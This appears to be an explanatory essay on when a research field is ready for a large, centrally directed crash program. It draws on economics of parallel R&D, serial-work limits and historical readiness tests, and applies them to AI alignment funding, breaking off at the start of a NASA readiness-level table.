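# When Is a Research Field Ready for a Crash Program?

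## What is a crash program, and what does it mean for a field to be ready for one?

A crash program is a large, centrally directed research effort that accepts high cost and duplicated work to reach a stated goal sooner. Governments usually start one during a war, an emergency, or a race with a rival. The most common examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. The word "crash" comes from the crash dive, in which a submarine's crew skips or shortens the normal steps of submerging. By late 1940 a US Army laboratory was building radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside the ordinary purchasing channels.

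People have since called for crash programs to cure cancer and, more recently, to make advanced AI systems safe. Some of these efforts succeeded, while others spent a great deal and failed. A field is ready for a crash program when one would bring the goal much closer than ordinary funding would. It is not ready if the extra money would achieve very little, or if researchers are about to reach the goal anyway.

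A crash program needs a goal definite enough that an outsider could check whether the program reached it, and one goal is better than many. Dan Turner-Evans argued that the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI, had too many challenges (26 at the time) to be a real moonshot, and the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* endorsed his criticism in 2026. The goal comes with a deadline, and most of the other features follow from that deadline. One office gets the authority to choose approaches and to make separate teams share what they find. The field gets far more money than it has ever had. Several teams attack the same obstacle by different methods, known as parallel paths, in the hope that one works, and builders may start on the factory before anyone knows which method it will use.

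Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, looked at the American research effort of the Second World War and defended its overlapping projects as insurance against failure. They argue that such projects, which would look inefficient in normal times, can be worth paying for when delay would do great harm.

Many writers now say "moonshot" instead, though some participants at a Federation of American Scientists event found the word tired and overhyped, according to Mohsin (2026) in *The Science of Moonshots*. People who use the word also disagree about what it covers. Matt Hourihan, a research-budget analyst, said in Inside Science's *What Makes a Modern 'Moonshot' Successful?* (2019) that resources, not big goals, characterize a moonshot. Mohsin emphasizes having a clear "what" and a clear "how".

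A crash program needs a goal as well as money, so some very large budget increases do not qualify. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) doubled between 1998 and 2003, but the money had no single target and no central office directed it. Steady growth is even less like a crash program, because it pays for more of what researchers already choose to do. It also accounts for most of the rise in American research spending. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an analysis of federal budgets which found that spending grew more through gradual increments than through leaps, and that agencies tended to drift back to their old trend after a leap.

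Large shared facilities are harder to distinguish from crash programs. The Large Hadron Collider, Europe's giant particle accelerator, cost an enormous amount, and Inside Science counts it among the modern moonshots. But a crash program ends, or should end, when it reaches its goal, and no single discovery marks the end of the collider's work. It is an instrument that physicists used to find the Higgs boson and still use to study other questions.

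### Two kinds of obstacle

Whether extra money helps depends on the obstacle. An obstacle is an engineering bottleneck if people can break the work of removing it into known tasks, even if these are hard, costly and uncertain. Suppose an old house needs new wiring before winter. An electrician can walk through it and list the circuits to replace and the walls to open. The crew will find unexpected problems behind the plaster, and the estimate will be wrong, but a second crew would still get the house finished sooner. Extra workers would not speed up every step, though, because they can't make new plaster dry faster. *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guidance on scheduling, gives the general rule that managers can shorten a program only by shortening its critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date.

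A conceptual bottleneck is an obstacle that needs a new idea, theory or definition, so nobody can yet list the tasks that would remove it. For example, three siblings want to divide their late mother's furniture fairly, but they can't say what fair means. It could mean giving each of them furniture of equal resale value, giving the piano to the one who plays, or giving something extra to the sister who nursed her. Hiring appraisers and movers wouldn't help, because an appraisal is useful only if they have agreed that price is what counts. Then one of them suggests that each person get a hundred points to bid on the pieces they want most. If the others accept, they can finish dividing the furniture in a weekend.

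A new idea can suddenly turn a conceptual bottleneck into an engineering one. Before that happens, money can help by keeping more people thinking about the problem for longer, but nobody can schedule when the idea will come.

Most real projects contain both kinds of obstacle, often intertwined. The electrician may find a fault that no manual covers, and the siblings still have to move the piano. Readiness is therefore a matter of degree. In *Moonshot Science*, which discusses a proposed cancer program, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) required a "sufficient" understanding of the basic science, enough that the effort could go into engineering a solution. The difficulty is judging how much is sufficient. They answered only "Perhaps" when they asked whether cancer research was ready.

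### Fields without a paradigm

The usual vocabulary for a field that is short of basic ideas comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used the word "paradigm" for an achievement striking enough to attract a lasting group of followers and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. People who share a paradigm also share rules and standards, and they can begin where the textbook leaves off. A field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards of success. Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton. Rival schools each explained the observations that suited them, and every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. In their books, these writers argued with the other schools as much as they investigated light.

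Kuhn's concept of a puzzle is the useful part of his account for anyone planning a program. He defines a puzzle as a problem that researchers can assume has a solution, with rules for what counts as one. Many urgent problems don't fit this definition, and his examples are a cure for cancer and a lasting peace. He compares such problems to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. Someone ingenious might solve one, but a program manager would have no grounds for promising a date, even with a thousand people working on it.

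A pre-paradigmatic field can still produce useful work. The early schools of optics supplied concepts and techniques that Newton drew on, and Kuhn says that fields seldom matured as abruptly as his outline suggests. "Pre-paradigmatic" also describes a whole field, while a bottleneck blocks a particular goal, so researchers who disagree about fundamentals may still be able to write a good task list for one limited project.

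### Why some people want a crash program for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Developers train a modern system on examples and feedback rather than writing its aims into it, so they have to find out afterwards what it has learned. A system that behaves well in their tests may behave differently in situations they did not test. With a weak system, people can usually notice and correct the fault. The greatest worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual task, because people might be unable to judge its work or stop it.

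Many people call alignment pre-paradigmatic. This means that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, according to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what it is for something to have goals and act on them). Researchers do broadly agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm, and many of Dovetail's projects are attempts to find definitions. Other researchers think the label fits some parts of alignment much better than others. To the extent that it fits, alignment looks like a poor candidate for a crash program.

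The argument for having a crash program anyway starts from how fast the rest of AI is advancing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An analysis from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found these horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It projected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR has also reported that models' AI research skills are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

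Rival companies in more than one country set this pace, not alignment researchers, and the solution has to exist before one of those companies builds a system that is unsafe without it. President Kennedy could pick a decade for the Moon landing, but nobody can pick one for alignment, or even say with much confidence when the time will run out. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80 percent range ran from 3 years to 100. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his range still extended past 2050.

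Ord does not think planners can wait for these ranges to narrow, because they will probably narrow only when the events are already happening. He also draws a lesson that fits less well with a crash program. If the date may be decades away, slow work such as founding a research field or training students could be very valuable, and a plan built entirely around the next few years would neglect it.

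### Too early and too late

Funders can therefore scale up too early, before the field is ready, or too late, after the time when scaling up would have done the most good.

Starting a crash program too early does much more harm than wasting the program's own budget. Admiral Eccles, a logistics specialist, described the other harms in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Crash Programs and Logistic Snowball* (1961). Skilled people are scarce, so an emergency program pulls them out of other work and bids up their pay. Managers start producing components before anyone has properly tested a prototype. Other programs have fixed budget ceilings, so they are cut back or canceled, and years of development may be lost. Eccles thought over-centralization was the worst problem because it "makes every mistake a big one." He was writing about weapons, but his point about scarce people applies even more to a young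 research field, where a few dozen hires can change what everyone works on.

Research can also suffer after a burst of funding ends. According to Issues in Science and Technology, after the NIH's budget doubled, it stayed nearly flat, the success rate for grant applications fell from 30 percent to 12 percent, and young researchers spent years stuck in low-paid postdoctoral jobs. Scientists who face those odds are likely to propose safe projects, which is especially harmful in a field that needs a new idea.

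Researchers who start early can also work on the wrong thing. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* calls this nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This is less of a problem for more general resources, such as money and trained people, because they can be redirected.

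Casadevall and Fang are less worried about failure. They report the fear that a failed program would damage public confidence in science, but judge the risk of aiming high to be low because even programs that missed their goals produced knowledge that others used. This is less reassuring for alignment than for cancer, because a by-product that proves useful twenty years later is a gain in medicine but doesn't help people who needed the main result by a certain date.

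Starting a crash program too late allows harm that an earlier result would have prevented. Gross and Sampat describe crises as situations in which losses mount while people wait, and they note that in the most extreme crises there may be no long run without success in the short run. Lost time can also be hard to make up. Some research is serial, meaning its steps must be done in order, so adding people cannot shorten it much. Ord saw this as a reason to start such research early, though he was less sure about it than about the other considerations he weighed.

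Gross and Sampat conclude that in a crisis it may be better to err on the generous side. To see when this holds, let *q* be the probability that the field is ready, *L* the loss from holding back when it is ready, and *W* the loss from scaling up when it is not. Scaling up has the lower expected loss when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently when *q* > *W*/(*L* + *W*). If *L* is nine times *W*, any probability above 10 percent is enough. So someone who thinks a late solution to alignment would be a catastrophe can consistently favor a crash program while expecting it to fail.

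The weakest part of this argument is *W*. If *W* is only money, it will be small next to a catastrophe. But if a premature program takes the few people who might have found the missing idea and assigns them to tasks a manager can already write down, *W* also includes the delay of that idea. It could then come close to *L*, and the threshold would rise toward 50 percent. The wartime effort that Gross and Sampat studied gives little guidance on this danger, because its leaders concentrated on applied work and held that basic research should be done before a crisis. Gross and Sampat also leave open whether there are failed crisis programs to learn from. Their case for generosity is strongest in fields where the basic work already exists.

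## When does more money bring a result sooner?

Money can shorten a research project in several ways, all of which involve some waste. Managers can assign more people to a task, though each new person usually adds less than the last. They can begin a step before they have all the results of the previous one. They can also pursue parallel paths, expecting most of the work to prove unnecessary. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, by the economist F. M. Scherer (2011), gives these as the reasons faster weapons development costs more.

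### The price of a year

Scherer had worked out the cost of parallel paths much earlier. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagined a problem for which researchers can list many possible approaches, each with the same modest chance *p* of working. One approach fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is

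1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, this comes to 89 percent, even though any single approach would probably fail.

A manager could get that 89 percent chance of success by running all ten approaches at once, or by trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success. Trying them one at a time is slower but cheaper, because an early success makes the remaining attempts unnecessary. The table applies Scherer's formulas to ten approaches that each take a year and cost $1 million.

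| Schedule | Average time until success or giving up | Average cost | Cost per year saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach a year | 4.5 years | $4.5 million | – |
| Two a year | 2.5 years | $5.0 million | $0.25 million |
| Five a year | 1.3 years | $6.6 million | $1.5 million |
| All ten at once | 1 year | $10 million | $10 million |

Trying two approaches a year instead of one saves two years and costs about half a million dollars more. Going from five to ten saves only four months and costs another $3.4 million, because the manager pays for all ten before learning whether any of them works. Scherer found that the curve kept this general shape when he let the approaches differ in cost or odds of success. If researchers learn from failed attempts, speeding up costs even more, because teams that start on the same day can't use one another's results.

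General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, told Scherer that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer attributed this to overhead. A project that drags on keeps paying for its offices and staff, so a very slow schedule can cost more than a moderate one. This is a reason to avoid very slow schedules, but it doesn't show that a crash program would cost less than a moderate one.

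How much to spend on speed depends on how much people gain from each year of having the result. In Scherer's calculations, the larger that gain, the more approaches it is profitable to run at once. Even so, Scherer found that splitting the work into two rounds had a large advantage. In one of his examples, each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success. The most profitable one-year plan used 108 attempts and had a 66 percent chance of success. When he allowed a second year, the best plan used up to 174 attempts, succeeded 83 percent of the time and took 1.4 years on average. Third and fourth rounds added little profit. So an urgent program may still do well to hold back some of its money until the first results are in, unless its deadline is too close for a second round.

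### Nelson's fighter planes

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel paths, using the example of a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is good, which is 40 percent likely. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months.

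With one prototype, the plane costs $90 million on average and takes 58 months. A second prototype cuts the average cost to $88 million and the time to 50.8 months. A third saves about four more months but raises the average cost to $90.8 million. Nelson thought the third was worth buying if the Air Force valued each month saved at $1 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper option. The Air Force could build one prototype, test it, and start a second only if the first was poor. With up to three prototypes built this way, the plane costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months. Running all three at once saves 19 months but costs about $10 million more, which could easily be a good bargain.

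Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, said that parallel development is most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's summary of the paper adds that early work should be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. The 20-month test does this for the fighter plane, because without it the Air Force would have three prototypes and not know which one to develop.

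In Scherer's own examples, researchers could also list candidates and recognize one that worked. Thomas Edison reportedly tried 1,600 filament materials for his electric lamp, DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon, and the Manhattan Project initially backed five ways of making bomb material. Researchers facing a conceptual bottleneck may be unable to list candidates or test them, and the formula can't be applied until they can do both.

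### How much work is duplicated?

Growth economists have tried to measure how much research effort is wasted when many people work at once. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999), Charles Jones and John Williams model the pace of discovery as proportional to research effort raised to a power λ (lambda). Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is below 1. Jones and Williams call this second case "stepping on toes." For example, two researchers may unknowingly make the same improvement to a printer, or two companies may deliberately race for the same patent.

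Jones and Williams could not determine λ precisely, but they estimated that it is at least about 0.5. They multiplied a return on research of at least 30 percent by research spending of at least 2.2 percent of output, then divided by productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year. They mention an earlier estimate of about 0.2 but distrust it, partly because it relies on patent counts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and acknowledge that λ is hard to estimate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, uses 0.5 for the computing power that companies put into research.

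To double the pace of discovery, a funder needs about 2.5 times the effort if λ is 0.75, 4 times if it is 0.5, and 32 times if it is 0.2. The cost rises faster than the effort if the program bids up pay, as Admiral Eccles warned.

Societies may still spend too little on research. With λ at 0.5, a typical version of Jones and Williams's model has the economy spending only about 60 percent of the best amount, mainly because inventors capture only part of the value they create. A central office can prevent some duplication. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, a theoretical article about competing firms, concludes that uncertainty justifies some duplicated work but that competition can produce too much of it. A crash program that makes its teams share results might therefore do better than an economy-wide λ suggests.

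### When all the paths fail together

But central direction has its own drawback. Scherer observed that when one organization runs several approaches at once, they all tend to follow a narrow line that its professional leaders favor. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, one way of protecting a missile's warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. The earlier calculation of 89 percent does not apply to approaches chosen this way, because it assumes that they are independent.

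Suppose ten teams all rely on the same premise, which has a 30 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each team has an independent 20 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. If it is false, they all fail. The program's overall chance of success is therefore 0.3 × 0.89, or 27 percent.

Some of this drop reflects a harder problem, since each team now has only a 6 percent chance overall. If the ten teams were independent, there would still be a 46 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The rest of the drop, from 46 to 27 percent, comes from the teams failing together. Hiring more teams barely helps, because even a thousand could not raise the program's chance of success above 30 percent.

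A new premise helps much more. If five of the ten teams switch to a different premise, equally plausible and independent of the old one, the chance of success rises from 27 to 36 percent with no increase in the budget. A conceptual bottleneck limits what money can do because the budget pays for more attempts within existing ideas when the field needs another idea. A program with ten teams in ten cities may look well diversified even though every team depends on the same premise.

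The same concern appears in alignment. Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training program for alignment researchers, argued for more parallel work in the memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023). He wrote that the existing teams might not have enough time, and that researchers should pursue agendas that fail for different reasons. He called the field pre-paradigmatic and treated this as a reason to want more plans. This fits the arithmetic if the new people bring different premises. If most of them join whichever agenda has the most money, they increase *n* but don't change the 30 percent.

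### Work that has to wait its turn

Even well-chosen parallel work can't shorten a project below the time its serial steps take. Suppose a project would take ten years at the normal pace, and six of those years are serial. If extra staff do the other four years' work ten times faster, the project takes 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 years, which is about one and a half times as fast. If only one year is serial, the same tenfold speedup on the rest cuts the project to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 years, which is more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats it as a hard upper bound on what parallel work can gain.

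Duplication makes the comparison worse. If λ is 0.5, doing the parallel part ten times faster takes a hundred times the effort, and a funder could pay for all of that and still wait more than six years.

The growth models have no such limit. In them, with any fixed λ above zero, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) asks readers to imagine engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulation of the production line would let engineers run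 many tests at once. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually constrained progress more than this limit has, so the limit matters most when effort grows very quickly, as in a crash program.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the serial limit is the main constraint on alignment. His post *a note about differential technological development* criticizes researchers who justify advancing AI's abilities by saying they advance alignment even more. In his toy model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AI as generally capable as people is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the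 25-year pieces, even if the same work completes all 900 person-years of parallel research.

Soares classes observing the behavior of existing AI systems as parallel work. He can imagine many researchers studying an artificial mind at once, given good enough tools. He classes theory and the search for the right concepts as serial work. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. He adds that a field sometimes needs a new generation of researchers, trained on a half-right framework and young enough to replace it.

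One commenter replied that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. Another answered that the choice of examples was no accident, because alignment is still far from being a well-specified engineering problem, but agreed that an enormous number of engineers could probably help once someone had worked out how to approach it. So the two may disagree only about whether alignment has become an engineering problem yet.

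One reader found the argument persuasive if alignment requires a comprehensive theory, but thought a less rigorous "craft" might be enough for AI systems of limited ability, which could then help with the next stage. Another pointed out that people often can't tell in advance which work is serial, and may learn this from the results of parallel work. This weakens the advice to put theory first, but it doesn't shorten the serial work.

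Soares has also suggested that strong new researchers in alignment tend to start their own directions and do little to speed up anyone else's. In the worst case, every direction takes exactly 30 years to succeed, so a hundred directions produce a result no sooner than one. If each direction instead has the same small chance of succeeding in any given year, with an average wait of 30 years, the first of ten independent directions succeeds after 3 years on average. A mixture of the two seems more realistic. If every direction needs 15 years of groundwork followed by an uncertain wait averaging another 15, ten directions reduce the average time to the first success from 30 years to 16.5, and a hundred reduce it only to a little over 15.

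Soares made up his 25 years to illustrate a point, so we can't use the toy model to determine how much of alignment is serial. It does show that a planner would most want to know how long the serial part takes. If it takes longer than the time available, no amount of spending on parallel work will bring the result in time, but if it is short, most of the usual arguments for spending heavily apply.

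### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

All these calculations need inputs that funders of basic research rarely have, such as a reliable estimate of the chance that an untried approach will work. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the value of extra spending with almost no information. He meant it for problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving a famous conjecture, where people don't know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten.

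He supposes that each problem has a threshold. Spending below it achieves nothing, and spending that reaches it solves the problem completely. The planner doesn't know where the threshold is, so Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, which makes it log-uniform. The threshold is then as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 billion and $10 billion. If it must lie somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

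ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose the range runs from $10 million to $100 billion, or four factors of ten. Spending $100 million covers one of them and gives a 25 percent chance of success. Spending $1 billion covers two and gives 50 percent. Raising the chance to 75 percent costs another $9 billion. In a follow-up on whole research fields, Cotton-Barratt considered a field with many separate problems and expected logarithmic returns there too.

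This is quite favorable to large programs. Within the range, each tenfold increase in spending remains useful, and a past failure is no reason to give up. If a funder has spent $100 million without success, the chance that the next $900 million will work rises from 25 to 33 percent, because the failure has ruled out the easiest quarter of the possibilities. But each additional dollar buys less. An extra million adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success after a failed $100 million, and about 0.02 after a failed $1 billion.

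One problem with the log-uniform assumption, and an important one for a crash program, is that the planner must choose an upper limit on the cost. If $10 billion fails, the formula implies that the next $90 billion is certain to succeed, but only because the planner assumed at the start that $100 billion would be enough. Raising the limit to $10 trillion cuts the gain in the chance of success from 25 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending to 17. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems may be impossible, and *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which the laws of physics might forbid.

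Cotton-Barratt also offers the even spread only as a rough approximation and describes cases where it fails. If people already know a slow, repetitive method that would work for $50 billion, for instance, much of the probability should be at that figure. Early commenters on *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether the argument's all-or-nothing success was realistic. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that a related argument, in which returns diminish because lines of inquiry differ enormously in promise, largely assumes its conclusion.

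The formula also leaves out time, so a billion dollars spent in two years counts the same as a billion spent over forty, even though the point of a crash program is to spend the money quickly. If the problem requires 25 years of work that must be done in sequence, the 50 percent is the chance of eventual success, and the chance of success within ten years is zero.

Finally, the even spread averages over fields in very different conditions. If a planner expects a 25-point gain from raising the budget from $100 million to $1 billion, that could be the average of two equally likely cases: a 50-point gain if the remaining obstacles are engineering bottlenecks, and no gain if they are conceptual. A planner who can't tell which case applies has to budget for the average, while one who can would spend the extra $900 million only on the engineering bottlenecks.

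## What tests of readiness have been proposed?

Since the early 1960s, scientists, philosophers and government auditors have proposed ways to judge how ready a field is. Most of them wanted to know which fields to fund, whether governments should direct research at all, or why new weapons arrive late, and were not thinking about crash programs.

### Ripe fields and competent people

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a center of American nuclear research, expected scientists to ask for more money than society could give them, so that governments would have to choose between whole fields. *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964; first published in 1963) proposes five criteria. Three concern what a field is worth to technology, to neighboring sciences and to society. The other two concern the field itself and amount to a simple test of readiness: whether the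 field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are really competent.

Weinberg tried his criteria on five fields. He gave molecular biology top marks for its readiness and its people. Striking successes came almost every month, and researchers had just cracked the code by which triples of bases specify the amino acids in proteins. He thought this work would supply the insights needed for problems such as cancer. People still dispute how ready cancer research was. Money no longer limited molecular biology, so he wanted the government to pay for more graduate students and research fellows.

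The behavioral sciences also had able people, but Weinberg doubted that those people could see how to attack their important problems. These fields lacked "deeply fruitful, and generally accepted, points of departure," which is close to Kuhn's description of a field without a paradigm. Asking whether a field has such starting points is the most useful part of Weinberg's test, because a field full of clever people can easily seem ready for more money even when it has none.

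His other grades proved less accurate. He judged nuclear energy very ripe, and expected that a tenth of the effort going into human spaceflight could produce, within ten or fifteen years, reactors able to use the vast stores of uranium and thorium in the earth's crust. Such reactors are still rare, partly because ordinary uranium stayed cheap. He was less sure about human spaceflight because nobody had properly studied how people would tolerate radiation and weightlessness, but astronauts walked on the Moon six years later.

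In *Two Open Letters* (1964), Victor Weisskopf and Weinberg agreed on the three criteria of worth but not on how high-energy physics scored. Weinberg called the field remote from the rest of science, and it may matter that he ran a nuclear laboratory. Weisskopf, who ran CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, replied that the field studied the particles on which all matter depends. They were arguing about worth, but readiness is just as easy to argue over, and the people who know a field best usually want it to grow.

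Allan Bromley, a physicist who later became science adviser to President George H. W. Bush, recalled in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* (2003) that he had enjoyed reading surveys of physics until he had to use them in the White House. Enthusiasts had written them, so everything in them sounded worthy of more money. An earlier survey committee, which he chaired and on which Weinberg sat, had added a class of "structural" criteria covering the available scientists, instruments and institutions. An outsider can count these without trusting anyone's opinion about whether the field is ripe.

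### Can anyone direct science from the center?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, doubted that central direction could work in any science. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares shelling peas with assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. People shelling peas can divide the pods and work in separate rooms without shelling any fewer. People assembling the puzzle can't divide the pieces this way, because few of the pieces in any one person's share will fit together. They do best working in sight of one another, each looking for the next piece that someone else's move has made possible.

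Polanyi thought that science advances the way a group assembles a jigsaw puzzle. He argued that a single authority would reduce the group's effectiveness to that of the one person in charge and bring scientific progress "virtually to a standstill."

He offered evidence from his own life. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC program and were asked to name a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could not have been aiming at the bomb when he developed the theory, because the bomb depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that nobody had yet made.

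The other episode began later that year, when a British government committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that universities ought to take up. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, who had signed the request, called the committees' reports "rather disappointing." Polanyi concluded that funders should find the "growing points" of science, where distinguished work is already appearing, and move money there from fields that are becoming less productive.

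The bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi, because a huge, centrally directed program was building it while he and Russell were struggling to answer, unable to think of it. He admitted that he had set aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories, and he accepted that scientists might turn to public tasks in an emergency. His argument depends on nobody knowing the end result in advance. That was true of relativity when Einstein began, but by 1945 the bomb's builders knew what they were trying to make.

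Polanyi gives a good reason not to direct the search for a missing idea, but a much weaker reason not to direct work toward a known result. He also assumes that a director would place every piece of the puzzle. A director could instead choose which part to finish first, let the helpers decide how to place the pieces, and stop rival teams from hiding their results. That would bring the helpers closer to the arrangement Polanyi wanted.

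### Waiting for a complete theory

In the 1970s a group of researchers in Starnberg, West Germany, tried to work out when outsiders can steer a science. Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn called their idea the "finalization" of science, from the Latin *finis*, an end or purpose. They built on Kuhn and divided the development of a science into three phases.

In the exploratory phase, researchers gather and sort observations without a theory to organize them. Once they have a basic theory, they enter a phase in which the gaps in that theory determine what to study next, so outside goals would mostly distract them. In the final phase, the basic theory is complete. Researchers can extend it in many directions and have no scientific reason to prefer one over another, so a government or an industry can supply the goal.

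In finalization, the outside goal shapes the new theory that researchers build, as well as how they apply finished theory. For example, physicists had the basic equations of fluid motion by the middle of the nineteenth century. Aircraft designers later needed special theories of how air flows close to a wing, and they developed these to meet the needs of aviation, not to fill a gap in the basic physics.

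If the thesis were right, funders should never try to steer a science before its basic theory is complete. Critics replied that the Starnberg group had never shown that a science must reach any particular internal state before outside goals can guide it. One reason was that the group had not shown that theories are ever complete in a sense that determines whether outside goals can guide the science. Classical mechanics looked complete to many physicists until relativity and quantum theory replaced its foundations, yet engineers had been using it successfully for two centuries and still do.

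The original 1973 paper also gives two reasons besides mature theory why a science may open itself to outside goals. Researchers may partly give up the search for causal explanations, as in psychology, or they may have to combine ecological approaches with older analytical ones. Some practical successes also came long before any theory. Edward Jenner, for example, vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s, decades before scientists accepted that germs cause disease.

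These objections do not refute the weaker claim that people can plan more reliably when they understand the causes that matter for the task. Planners may not need to understand anything else.

### Vaccines and reading lessons

The science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, the economist of the fighter-plane example, came close to this weaker claim in a 2008 article in *Nature*. They asked why research had done so much more for vaccination than for teaching children to read, even though both matter a great deal and researchers have studied both extensively. Their answer was three rules, which Hill sets out in *Three rules for technological fixes*.

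Under the cause-and-effect rule, the technology itself must account for most of what solves the problem. A vaccine deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Methods of teaching reading depend on teachers, training and schools, any of which can fail.

Another rule requires fairly uncontroversial criteria for judging the effects. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson thought such criteria helped doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers coordinate. Vaccines have faced opposition from the start, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute. No method of teaching reading has won lasting or widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that results had improved over a century.

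The remaining rule is that research contributes most when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists." In vaccination, that core is the vaccine, which people first developed through trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and which researchers have been improving for more than two hundred years. Reading research has no equivalent core that everyone can work on.

Sarewitz and Nelson wanted funders to keep supporting research on problems that fail the rules, but to describe it honestly as exploration that might succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure.

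*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by the economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), found that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard core to improve, though his first results were partly luck. Meeting all three rules doesn't guarantee success either, because technical change is too unpredictable. The paper concluded that the rules work best for screening out unpromising routes, after which a funder can back several of the rest.

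Screening can also go wrong, as it may have for climate change. Hill reports that the paper proposing the rules applied them to that problem and favored research on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper and have spread around the world, while air-capture plants still remove only a tiny share of emissions. This is not a clean test of the rules, because governments and companies spent much more on solar power. But a solar cell on its own would have done well under all three rules. It turns sunlight into electricity by a mechanism physicists understand, anyone can measure its cost and output, and it was already a standard product in 2008. It looks less promising only as part of the much larger problem of replacing the world's energy system, so the result depends on how broadly someone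 defines the problem.

### NASA's scale and the Pentagon's overruns

Sarewitz and Nelson asked for an existing core but didn't say how well developed it should be. Engineers have a scale for this. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised a version with seven levels in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level and the evidence that a technology needs to pass it. In simplified form, the levels are these:

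| Level | What the developers have done |
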